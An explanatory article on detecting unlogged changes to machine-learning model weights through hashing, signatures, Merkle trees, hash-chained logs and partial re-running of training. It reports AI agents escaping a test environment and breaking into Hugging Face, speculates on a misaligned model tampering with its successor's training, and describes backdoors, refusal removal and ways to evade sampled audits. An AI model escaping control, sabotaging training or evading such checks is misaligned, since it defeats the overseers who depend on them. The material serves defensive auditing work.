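# Detecting Unlogged Changes to Machine-Learning Models by Comparing Snapshots

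## Snapshots, logs and what counts as an unlogged change

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned in training, called weights, rather than on instructions a programmer wrote. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, commonly has billions of weights. The weights and the architecture (the fixed arrangement of calculations that uses them) together determine what the model computes. Anyone who can overwrite the weights file can change how the model behaves, and nobody can see the change by reading through the file.

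Developers often change a model's weights to teach it a task or correct a fault. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. A careful developer keeps an update log, which records the author, time and content of each authorised change to the weights. An unlogged modification is a change to the model that has no matching entry in the log, so the search for one has to start from the model itself.

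That search relies on snapshots, which are records of the model at particular moments. A snapshot can be a saved copy of the weights, usually called a checkpoint, or a list of the model's answers to set inputs. A checkpoint is complete, but only someone who has the weights file can make one. Any user can collect answers, but these cover only the inputs they tried.

### How the check runs

The check has four steps: take snapshots of the model at intervals, compare each with an earlier one, match the differences to entries in the update log, and investigate any difference that has no matching entry.

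Comparing snapshots works only if the first snapshot is genuine. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) presents an audit for publicly released models that someone may have altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The audit compares a suspect model with a trusted original. An attacker who passes off the altered model as the original needs to do nothing more to defeat the audit, because the difference between the two files is then zero.

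A simple way to compare two sets of saved weights is to compute a hash of each file, a short value that in practice differs whenever the file differs. A fuller comparison subtracts the earlier weights from the later ones and studies the weight difference, written ΔW. To compare recorded answers, one can count those that changed or run a statistical test.

To match a log entry to a difference between two snapshots, the entry must account for the whole difference, not just have a plausible date. If the log shows one fine-tuning run between Monday's snapshot and Friday's, the weights should differ, but the difference could also include an unauthorised edit made that week. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a way for customers to check fine-tuning that a provider carries out for them, matching hashes confirm that nobody has tampered with the stored records, but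 only re-running the computation confirms that the provider did the recorded training honestly. Frequent snapshots make matching easier, because an interval with no authorised update should show no difference. They also leave less time for somebody to make a change and reverse it unseen.

A log can also record an update when the weights have not changed. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied Pythia, a family of public language models released with snapshots from many stages of training, and required each snapshot to have a distinct hash. The series for the version with 2.8 billion weights failed this check because files labelled as different stages held identical weights. Nothing suggests an attack, but the labels were wrong, and a researcher who trusted them would have mistaken copies of one model for different stages of training.

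The procedure suits a finished model better than one still in training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that the weights change at every training step, so there is no stable hash to check against. A complete record would need the weights before and after each step, along with the training examples, random seeds and settings that produced the change. Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to become a serious bottleneck.

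### Unlogged, silent, or not a change to the weights at all

A silent update is a change that the provider does not disclose to users. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) restricts the term to changes that materially affect what users experience. Whether the developer logged the change is a separate matter. A developer who fine-tunes a model and logs the work without telling anyone has made a silent update but not an unlogged change. A publicly announced update is still an unlogged change if the engineer forgets to log it. An intruder's edit is normally both silent and unlogged until someone finds it.

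Besides the model's weights, a deployed system includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text), filters that screen inputs and outputs, tools and document stores that the model can use, and routing software that decides which model answers each request. It also relies on the programs and chips that carry out the calculations. A new system prompt can alter every answer without any change to the weights. Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer, which includes differences between a provider's chatbot and the version it offers to programmers.

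A change in numerical precision is a borderline case. Providers often quantise a model, rounding its weights so that it runs faster and uses less memory. Abraham and Bucknall place quantisation in the model layer, which is reasonable because the servers then compute with different numbers. But the developer's master copy stays the same, and a log of training updates may not cover the change. A developer who wants to explain every difference seen in deployment therefore needs a deployment log too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend one that records who approved each release, what tests were run beforehand and how the developer intended the model to behave.

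A monitor can correctly detect a change that comes from the hardware and not from the model's weights. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends a model the same prompts every few hours, in 800 short requests each time, and compares the answers with a baseline. When enough evidence of a shift accumulates, the monitor records a change and takes the latest answers as its new baseline. In December 2025 it recorded a change at the hosting company Parasail, whose staff confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had moved to another hardware supplier.

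Unlogged changes can come from mistakes, insiders, intruders, or AI agents with permission to write to the developer's systems. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents from 2025 in which altered system prompts for xAI's chatbot Grok reached users. Mistakes and insiders were both involved in these incidents. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely deliberate attackers and insiders moderately likely, especially executives, who can often override security controls. They are more tentative about AI agents, suggesting that a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training but that current models probably lack the ability. That judgement seems less secure now that autonomous OpenAI agents have escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models.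 The agents attacked outside servers, not a successor's weights, but the two tasks require some of the same skills.

The check does not detect poisoned training data, which Banerjee and Aarne regard as the main route of attack, ahead of direct edits to the weights. If someone slips harmful examples into a dataset and the developer trains on it in good faith, the weights change, the log has an entry for the run, and repeating the run on the same data gives the same result. The change is fully logged even though it is in substance unauthorised, so catching it requires inspecting the data or the model's behaviour.

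### Who compares, and what they can see

The developer can see the weights, the log and the serving system, and can in principle carry out all four steps. Outsiders usually have much less access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard terms for levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. With white-box access, the tester can examine the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input. Grey-box access falls between the two, and the most useful thing it adds for change detection is output probabilities. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and some providers will return the log probability (the logarithm of the probability) of the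 most likely candidates. Other fields may use these terms differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a grey-box investigator has the deployment logs and prompts but not the weights.

None of these levels includes the update log. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation, source code and training data. Without the log, an auditor with complete access to the weights can prove that two snapshots differ but cannot tell whether the difference was authorised.

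Customers can verify even less. Most have only an endpoint, a network address at which a provider answers queries with a named model. A family name such as "GPT-5" can refer to a succession of versions, whereas a dated identifier is supposed to stay fixed. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that lets an outsider verify that the version answering queries is the one covered by the published safety evaluation. Some endpoints do at least return probabilities on request. Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of 710 working endpoints did so on OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to many providers. A customer can use these probabilities to detect that something has changed and ask about it, but cannot establish that the change was unlogged without seeing the log.

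Auditors fall somewhere between the two, depending on what the developer allows. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation after the Hugging Face break-in consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report.

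Goyal and colleagues simulated audits in which they varied the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power, and found that the benefit of more access depends on the task. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals in estimating how differently the model treats two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both experiments used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large models, but the second result suggests that relying on answers the developer collected is risky for any auditor.

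### Did anything change, what changed, and does it matter?

A comparison can answer three different questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames the first as a test of whether the model's parameters are the same at both times. A customer with access only to an endpoint cannquite test this. Outputs can shift while the weights stay the same, as happened at Parasail. A change to the weights may also leave the outputs on the tested inputs unchanged, as with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The customer can test whether the outputs come from the same distribution. Chauvin and colleagues define their task this way and do not try to distinguish a new model from new hardware.

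Finding out what changed usually requires access to the model's weights. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) proposes a method that compares the weights of a trusted original and a fine-tuned version, and scores the difference by its resemblance to known examples of harmful and harmless fine-tuning, without querying the model. The score is evidence of the type of training that took place. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating weight comparisons as indicators and not as automatic proof of what caused an incident.

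Whether a change matters is the hardest of the three questions to settle, because the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effects and a behavioural test covers only the behaviour someone chose to test.

| Evidence | Access required | Did anything change? | What changed? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of stored weights | The files, or hashes from a trusted source | Yes or no, for that file | No information | No information |
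| Recomputed training | Weights, data, code and settings | Whether the logged update accounts for the difference | Which step departs from the log | No direct information |
| Fixed test set | An endpoint | Only if tested answers shift | Which tested abilities moved | For the tested behaviour only |
| Statistical tests on outputs | An endpoint, preferably with log probabilities | Yes or no, with some rate of error | Little | Little |
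| Weights and activations | White-box | Yes or no | Where in the model, and sometimes what kind of training | Indirect clues |

### False alarms, missed changes and noise

A model may give different answers to the same prompt, and any check that depends on those answers has to account for this repeat-run noise. Some of the noise is intentional, since language models normally pick each token at random according to the probabilities they have computed. The rest remains even when random sampling is switched off, because servers process many users' requests together, the mix of requests slightly affects the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and saw the log probabilities fluctuate around their averages throughout.

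In an invented example, a tester puts the same 100 questions to a model on two occasions and counts the answers that differ. Four such comparisons on an unchanged model give counts of 1, 2, 2 and 4, which are all noise. The tester then makes four planted changes, which are deliberate modifications used to test whether a detector catches them, and the counts are 3, 5, 6 and 9. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, because one unchanged comparison scored higher than one of the planted changes. An alarm that sounds at 5 or more gives no false alarms but misses the change that scored 3. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches all four changes but adds one false alarm, from the unchanged comparison that scored 4.

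Researchers use the AUC (also written AUROC) to judge a detector without choosing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Here the changed case scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of changed and unchanged cases, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Hurtado reports an AUC of 0.95 for distinguishing 57 models with their refusals removed from 37 harmless derivatives. The harmless derivatives had also been changed, by ordinary fine-tuning or merging, so the figure measures how well the method identifies one kind of change, not how well it detects any change. With a fixed threshold applied to model families not used to set it, the audit missed 4 of the 57 and had a false-alarm rate of 0.11. That rate may be tolerable for screening a batch of suspect models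 once, but a daily check would produce about 40 false alarms a year. These would very likely outnumber the real unlogged changes, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

Monitors that run continuously therefore tend to use strict thresholds. When Chauvin and colleagues watched live endpoints, with no means of confirming what they found, they reported a change only if their measure of difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. This rule keeps false alarms rare but will miss some small changes. A developer who holds the weights can avoid that trade-off when checking whether the file has changed, since an unchanged file gives the same hash every time. It remains uncertain whether the servers are running that file and whether anyone could have altered the log.

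## Comparing stored weights with hashes, signatures and an update log

A developer who holds the weights can check a snapshot by comparing hashes, without running the model. This catches a change to a single weight as reliably as the replacement of the whole model. The main difficulties are keeping the log trustworthy and dealing with changes between snapshots or after the weights are loaded from disk.

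### Hashing a snapshot

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit value for a file of any size, and nobody has yet found two different files with the same value. Changing one weight produces a completely different value, so similar hashes do not indicate similar files.

Large models are stored as directories of very large files. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that cuts each large file into one-gigabyte chunks, C₁ to Cₙ, hashes each chunk, and then hashes the list of results to give H(H(C₁), …, H(Cₙ)). On a machine with 128 virtual processors, the program hashed the 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in about a second. The 2,276 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes because the files did not fit in memory and the disk became the bottleneck. In a separate test, saving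 a one-terabyte file took 69 minutes and hashing it took another 13. Hashing every checkpoint is therefore practical for a developer who already saves them.

### Finding which tensor changed

A single hash for the whole model shows whether two snapshots differ, but not where. The developer can locate a difference by hashing each tensor separately. A tensor is a named block of weights, such as the matrix for one part of one layer, and a large language model has hundreds of them.

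The developer then arranges these hashes in a Merkle tree by joining neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until one value remains, the root hash. To compare two snapshots, the developer compares their root hashes. If these match, all the tensors match. If they differ, the developer compares the two hashes below each root, follows whichever branch differs, and repeats this down the tree. If one tensor has changed, finding it takes three steps among eight tensors and ten among 1,024.

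A computer can compare 1,024 pairs of hashes in an instant, so the developer gains little speed from the tree. The tree is more useful to an outside auditor who is allowed to see only part of the model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses Merkle trees to prove that a particular document belongs to a training set, and the same proof works for tensors. The developer shows the auditor one tensor and the ten neighbouring hashes along its path to the root. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the published root, without seeing the other 1,023 tensors.

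When a level of the hash tree has an odd number of hashes, Xu and colleagues duplicate the last one to make a pair. The tensor lists a, b, c and a, b, c, c therefore have the same root hash, so the developer should record the number of tensors alongside the root. Each tensor's hash should also cover its name, shape and number format, because the same bytes read in a different shape make a different tensor.

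Locating a difference this way works best for a targeted edit. Ordinary fine-tuning often changes nearly every tensor, and these authorised changes would hide an unauthorised edit made in the same interval.

### Signing the result

An intruder who replaces the weights can also replace a hash stored beside them so that the two still match. A digital signature prevents this because the signer produces it from the hash with a private key, and without that key the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the altered model. Anyone with the corresponding public key can check the signature.

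Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for such signatures, developed at the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signer lists the hash of every file in the model, including its configuration and its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and signs the list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's own files. To verify the model, a user checks the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends one signed list over separate signatures because users would otherwise have to fetch and check many pairs of files, which could become inconsistent.

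If a private key leaks, whoever obtains it can sign altered models. Sigstore, a free signing service that OMS supports, reduces this risk by using each key once. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that ties a new key to that account. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that signing added about half a second to the time needed for hashing.

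A signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. If someone altered the model before the developer signed it, the altered model has a valid signature.

### Chaining the log entries

The update log needs protection as well, since an intruder who changes the weights may also rewrite an old entry to explain the change. A hash chain makes rewriting detectable. For each new entry, the developer computes

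hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

where hₜ₋₁ is the value computed for the previous entry and h₀ is the hash of the starting model. Altering the fifth entry changes h₅, which changes h₆, and so on up to the latest value.

Xu and colleagues use this formula for a record of training steps. In the check they describe, an auditor recomputes the root hash of the training set and the entire chain, confirms that the first and last sets of weights are the expected ones, and checks that the reported test results agree with the entries.

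Each log entry should contain two root hashes along with its author, time and content: one for the weights the update started from and one for the weights it produced. Both are needed to match snapshots reliably. In this invented example, letters stand for root hashes.

| Day | Record | Starting weights | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Snapshot 1 | | A |
| Tuesday | Log entry 1: fine-tuning on customer questions | A | B |
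| Wednesday | Snapshot 2 | | B |
| Thursday | Log entry 2: fine-tuning on computer code | X | C |
| Friday | Snapshot 3 | | C |

The hashes show a gap in the log, even though the dates show one authorised run in each interval. Wednesday's snapshot matches the result of entry 1, which started from Monday's weights. Friday's snapshot matches the result of entry 2, but that run started from X, and no snapshot or log entry accounts for X. Somebody may have altered the model on Wednesday night, and Thursday's engineer may have unknowingly trained the altered version further. Or the engineer may have loaded the wrong file. If the developer kept the tensor hashes for X, comparing them with those for B will show where the two models differ.

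Suppose the person responsible later edits entry 2 to list B as its starting weights. The value h₂ changes, but only someone with a copy of the original h₂ will notice. A person who controls the whole log can recompute every later value so that the chain is consistent, or delete the most recent entries. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody else holds a copy of the latest value.

### Harmless changes that alter the hash

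A file's hash changes whenever its bytes change, even if the weights do not. Developers often convert models from pickle, an older file format that can run hidden code when opened, to safetensors, which stores only data. They also reshard models, dividing the same weights among a different number of files to suit different machines. Both operations change the files' hashes and cause a false alarm.

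Hashing a standard form of the tensors avoids these alarms. The developer loads the weights, sorts the tensors by name, writes out each tensor's name, shape, number format and values in a fixed order, and hashes the result. A model resharded from eight files to sixteen then has new file hashes but the same root hash. Programs that serve models to users sometimes rename tensors or join several into one, which changes the root hash, so the developer has to reverse those steps before comparing.

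Quantisation changes the numbers themselves. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible levels within each group of weights, so no standard form can make the two versions match without discarding most of the detail in the original. CoSAI calls for a new signature on every derived model, including quantised ones. The developer should likewise log quantisation as an update, with the method, the settings and both root hashes. If the method gives the same result each time, anyone with the original can repeat it and compare the results.

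Xu and colleagues round weights to eight decimal places before hashing, to reduce false alarms from tiny variations in computer arithmetic. Some false alarms remain because nearly identical values can round differently. For example, 0.1234567849 rounds to 0.12345678, but 0.1234567851 rounds to 0.12345679. In a model with billions of weights, small variations throughout would almost certainly push some across a rounding boundary. Coarser rounding would reduce the number of alarms but allow an attacker to make small changes undetected. When comparing saved copies of the same weights, which involves no arithmetic on the weights, it is better to hash the exact values.

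A standard form of the tensors also leaves out the rest of the model. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research on backdoors that an attacker can create by changing only the architecture. A developer should therefore keep the file hashes as well as the root hash. If the file hashes differ but the root hash matches, the weights are unchanged, so the developer can focus on the configuration and any code stored with the weights.

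### How often to take snapshots

Someone might replace the model with an altered version and restore the original before the next snapshot. The chance of catching this depends on how long the alteration lasts, d, and the time between snapshots, T.

Suppose the alteration begins at time s after one snapshot. The next snapshot, at time T, catches it only if the alteration is still in place, which requires s + d to be at least T. The alteration must therefore begin within the last d of the interval. If it is equally likely to begin at any moment, the chance of this is d/T. If it lasts as long as the whole interval or longer, a snapshot is certain to catch it. The chance of detection is therefore

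P = min(1, d/T).

A week has 168 hours, so weekly snapshots catch a six-hour swap with probability 6/168, or about 3.6%. Daily snapshots catch it 25% of the time, and snapshots every six hours always do. If ten such swaps happened at independent random times, weekly snapshots would still miss all of them about 70% of the time. The developer always discovers a permanent alteration at the next snapshot, on average half an interval after it was made.

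Assuming a random start favors the developer, because an intruder who knows that snapshots happen every Sunday night can make the swap on Monday without risk of detection. The developer can prevent this by taking snapshots at unpredictable times. If snapshots occur randomly and independently, once every T on average, the chance of catching a swap that lasts d is 1 − e^(−d/T). For the six-hour swap and an average of one snapshot a week, that is 3.5%, slightly lower than before, but the intruder can no longer reduce it by careful timing.

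Frequent hashing is practical even for a very large model. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, hashing Llama-3.1-405B every six hours would occupy one machine for a little over two hours a day. The developer can save only the hashes each time and copy the full weights when a root hash has no matching log entry.

CoSAI also recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it into memory. This catches a swapped file whenever a server tries to use it, even if the file was in place only briefly, as long as nobody can alter it between the check and the load. Stored weights that a later training run may start from still need scheduled snapshots.

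### Current practice

Most signing today protects models on their way from a publisher to a user. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 carries an OMS signature. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also adopted the OMS format. Few publishers sign elsewhere. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research finding that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's own signing feature. Researchers had also found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could let attackers upload models under other people's names.

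The protection a signature provides depends on when the developer signs the model. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. CoSAI advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and considers another signature at publication worthwhile. When Google introduced the first stable version of the OMS software, it recommended signing during training and verifying the model before every use, including for further training. Google's assurance depends on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training systems. The early signature is more valuable for detecting unlogged changes inside a company, because staff have the most opportunity to alter the weights before publication.

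CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, an organisation signs each model as a single object. At the second, it links the signatures so that users can trace a model back to the models it came from. At the third, it adds signed statements about training and test results, which software can check against company policy before deployment. An organisation needs to reach at least the second level to notice a missing parent like the one in the example.

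The US research organisation RAND includes regular integrity checks in its list of security controls for model weights. It also recommends hashes and signatures, access restricted by role, secure backups, and a central inventory of models in use. RAND does not specify how often the integrity checks should run. A developer could satisfy the wording by checking once a week and still miss more than 96% of swaps that last six hours.

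In October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for businesses that use models whose weights anyone can download. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance advises businesses to "establish provenance before behavior". A business should use a signature to confirm that it has the publisher's original file before testing what the model does. If there is no signature, it should record the model's integrity as an open risk. The argument is that behavioural tests, however many, cannot establish which model is being tested.

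Help Net Security describes a case that supports this advice. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and the altered model handed over a software project's credentials when given the trigger. A tester who never used the trigger could easily have missed the backdoor, but comparing the model's hash with that of Alibaba's original would have revealed the change at once. Checking provenance would not help if the publisher's own release contained the backdoor, because the hash would match and the signature would be valid. Businesses therefore still need to test how a model behaves even if it passes the check.

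### Where hashes and logs fall short

A changed hash doesn't show whether the change matters, since flipping one unimportant bit and removing a model's safety training both produce a mismatch.

A log entry may also misdescribe the change it records. If someone had added other material to the customer questions in entry 1 of the example, the starting and resulting hashes would still match the snapshots. An auditor would have to repeat some of the training to check the entry's description.

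The person who made an unauthorised change may also write the log. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from 2024 that ByteDance had dismissed an intern for interfering with a model's training. An insider with permission to run training jobs could record unauthorised work as routine maintenance, and every hash would match.

File hashes also do not detect changes made to the weights after a server has loaded them. Researchers at the security company Eclypsium showed in October 2026 that an attacker with access to a server's supporting hardware could alter weights in the running machine's memory, Scripps News reported. Such a change leaves the stored file and its hash unchanged.

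### Witnesses, separate duties and hardware attestation

Developers can make the log harder to falsify by giving an outside party a copy of its latest hash. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, note that without such protection a developer could delete, edit or regenerate the records after training. In their system, the developer combines log entries in a Merkle tree and periodically publishes its root hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single participant can rewrite unnoticed. The root hash stays the same size however many entries it covers, and the entries remain private.

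An auditor or regulator who keeps dated copies of the latest chain value can detect the same tampering without a blockchain. If several parties keep copies, they need to compare them, because a dishonest developer could show each of them a different log. A public log such as Sigstore's makes this deception much harder. A hash could reveal confidential information, because an outsider could guess the contents of a short log entry and test the guess by hashing it. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, and Xu and colleagues take the same precaution with weights.

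Witnesses can show only that a record has not changed since they received it. They cannot tell whether it was originally accurate, or whether somebody changed the model without making an entry. Public signing logs are similarly limited, and Meiklejohn and colleagues explain that publishers have to watch the log themselves for signatures they did not intend to make.

Separation of duties addresses false entries more directly. The engineer who trains a model should not also control the log, the signing key and the snapshots. The storage system can record a hash automatically whenever the weights change, and a second person can approve the explanation. An insider then needs an accomplice or has to break into another system to hide a change. This separation is weaker against the executives whom Banerjee and Aarne worry about. An outside witness helps because an executive cannot order the witness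 to replace its copy of the hash.

For weights already loaded into memory, the main proposal is hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement about the software it is running. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a system from OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing services. The weights remain encrypted until the server proves that it meets conditions set by the model's developer. To do this, the server requests a single-use challenge from a key service, and the chip signs a statement that combines the challenge with a measurement of the running software. The key service releases the decryption key only if the statement is genuine and recent and the measurement matches the developer's conditions.

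OPAQUE designed the system to stop customers from misusing a developer's weights, not to detect changes in them. For the system to detect changes, the signed statement would also have to include the root hash of the weights as loaded. Even then, the statement would describe the model only at the moment of measurement, so the hardware would need to protect the memory afterwards or repeat the measurement.

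The public evidence for OPAQUE's system is limited. The company reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The demonstration that others can run uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors, the chips that run most large models. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on secure chips. An attacker who extracts a chip's key can sign a false statement, and the key service cannot distinguish it from a genuine one.

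## Checking a log by recomputing part of the training

If a log entry states that a developer produced snapshot B by fine-tuning snapshot A, a verifier has to repeat the logged training from A and see whether it produces B, because matching hashes cannot show that the entry describes the training accurately.

Repeating a whole training run takes about as much computation as the original. A developer may accept that for a short fine-tuning run, but is unlikely to for a large model that took weeks to train. Most schemes therefore divide the run into segments and repeat a random sample of them.

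### What the trainer has to record

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the approach as a way for a trainer to prove that it had done the work of training a model. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which examples it used in between, signatures of those examples, and details such as the architecture and settings. The verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next save, and measures how far apart the two results are. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the test as

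d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

where θᵢ is one saved set of weights, xᵢ the examples used next, g the training procedure, d a measure of distance and ε the margin of error that the verifier allows.

Recomputing part of a training run requires more than a checkpoint of the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what else a verifier needs: the running averages kept by the optimizer (the program that turns errors into weight changes), the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, and the place reached in the data. If any of these is missing, an honest run may fail to reproduce. A developer who wants to check a run later therefore has to plan for it before training starts.

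The trainer also has to commit to the whole record before learning which segments the verifier will choose. In ReplayAudit, the trainer seals the record with hashes, and the verifier then draws segments using a random number published after the sealing. If the trainer could see the draws as they happened, it would know when the last one had passed and could fake the rest of the record.

A verifier who re-runs training normally sees the weights and the data, which a commercial provider may refuse to show. *Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes that the customer choose a few layers of the model and a few steps of training to check. Protected hardware on the provider's side would then re-run that part and return only the verdict.

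### The chance of catching a false segment

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, one of them is false, and the verifier re-runs 50 at random. The chance that the false one is among the 50 is 50/1,000, or 5%. With N segments, of which k are false, and s re-run, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

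| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance that 50 re-runs include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 99.6% |

Sampling is therefore likely to catch a provider who skips a tenth of the work to save money, but likely to miss someone who alters the model once. An insider who edits the weights by hand mid-run, and records the edited weights as the result of that segment, falsifies only that segment. Every later segment passes because the trainer did compute it from the altered weights. To catch a single false segment with 95% probability, the verifier must re-run 950 of the 1,000 segments.

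Verifiers can try to improve the odds by re-running the most suspicious segments first. Proof-of-Learning gave priority to the largest weight changes. Xia and colleagues rank training steps by unusual changes in the reported error and unusually large updates, then sample more heavily from the top of the list. In test runs of 200 steps on a model with 7 billion weights, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, this ranking cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates, because the auditor spent much of its effort checking the wrong steps. Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes for these comparisons knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor would not know. The trainer also supplies the figures used for the ranking and can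 smooth them.

### Detection rates on small models

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how well sampling works on three kinds of small network with roughly 100,000 to 500,000 weights: a classifier for particle-physics data, a classifier for pictures of cats and dogs, and a network that reconstructs handwritten digits. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), the trainer puts the hashes of the epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier then re-runs ten segments of 50 steps each.

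In one attack, the trainer stopped early and filled the rest of the record with copies of the last checkpoint. When 10% of the run was fake, between 31% and 47% of the cheating runs passed, depending on the network. The formula predicts at most 35%, and the excess seems to be mostly due to chance in the random draws. When 30% was fake, 2–4% passed, and when half was fake, none did. SciCheck rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted the data labels or reversed the sign of some corrections to the weights, since both attacks affect every segment. It rejected no honest runs of the physics and digit networks, but it rejected 4.4% of honest runs of the picture classifier.

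Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a trainer might plant a backdoor by altering a single segment, and they estimate the chance of detecting this at only 1.5–12%.

Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the full procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model. Most of that was a complete training run that the verifier did itself to set the margin of error and build a statistical screen for suspicious runs. The screen contributed little, because a cheating trainer can copy the statistics of genuine training. For these fabricated runs, none of the statistical detectors had an AUC above 0.56, barely better than guessing. The extra computation is easier to justify if the verifier can use its own run to judge many submissions. For one small model, re-running every segment would probably take less computation.

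SciCheck, as described, also doesn't require the end of one segment to match the start of the next, or the last segment to end at the submitted model. A trainer could therefore record one run honestly and submit a different model, such as one with unlogged edits. Nguyen and colleagues note that comparing the hashes already in the record would detect these mismatches.

### A light record of every update

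Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every update and re-run about 1%. Saving the full weights each time would be far too slow, so their program multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed, narrower matrix, which leaves a much smaller summary called a sketch. For each update, it records a sketch of the weights before and after, similar summaries of the optimizer's state, and a hash of the examples used. It then decides whether to re-run the update using a number computed from the record, so the trainer can't know whether the update will be re-run before committing to the record.

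The sketch taken after each update must match the sketch taken before the next. Editing the weights between two updates will therefore probably cause a mismatch, which the program can detect without re-running either update. To avoid this, an attacker has to make the change during an update, for instance by training on undeclared text. The program has a 1% chance of re-running each such update, so it has a 63% chance of catching at least one if there are 100, and a 95% chance if there are about 300.

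Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, trained across two graphics processors, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It detected added, removed and substituted training text almost every time when the amount was at least what earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But Liu and Sharma spread the altered text evenly over the run, so the result does not carry over to an attacker who packs it into a few updates, each with only a 1% chance of being checked. They prove that an honest run always passes if its calculations repeat exactly, but they do not report a measured false-alarm rate.

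This check is also weaker if the suspect is an insider, because the program that does the re-running sits on the trainer's own machine and relies on disguised code to stop the trainer from tampering with it. Liu and Sharma gave an AI coding agent eight hours to forge a valid record, and it failed. They call this a minimal exercise and do not claim that the protection is exhaustively secure.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

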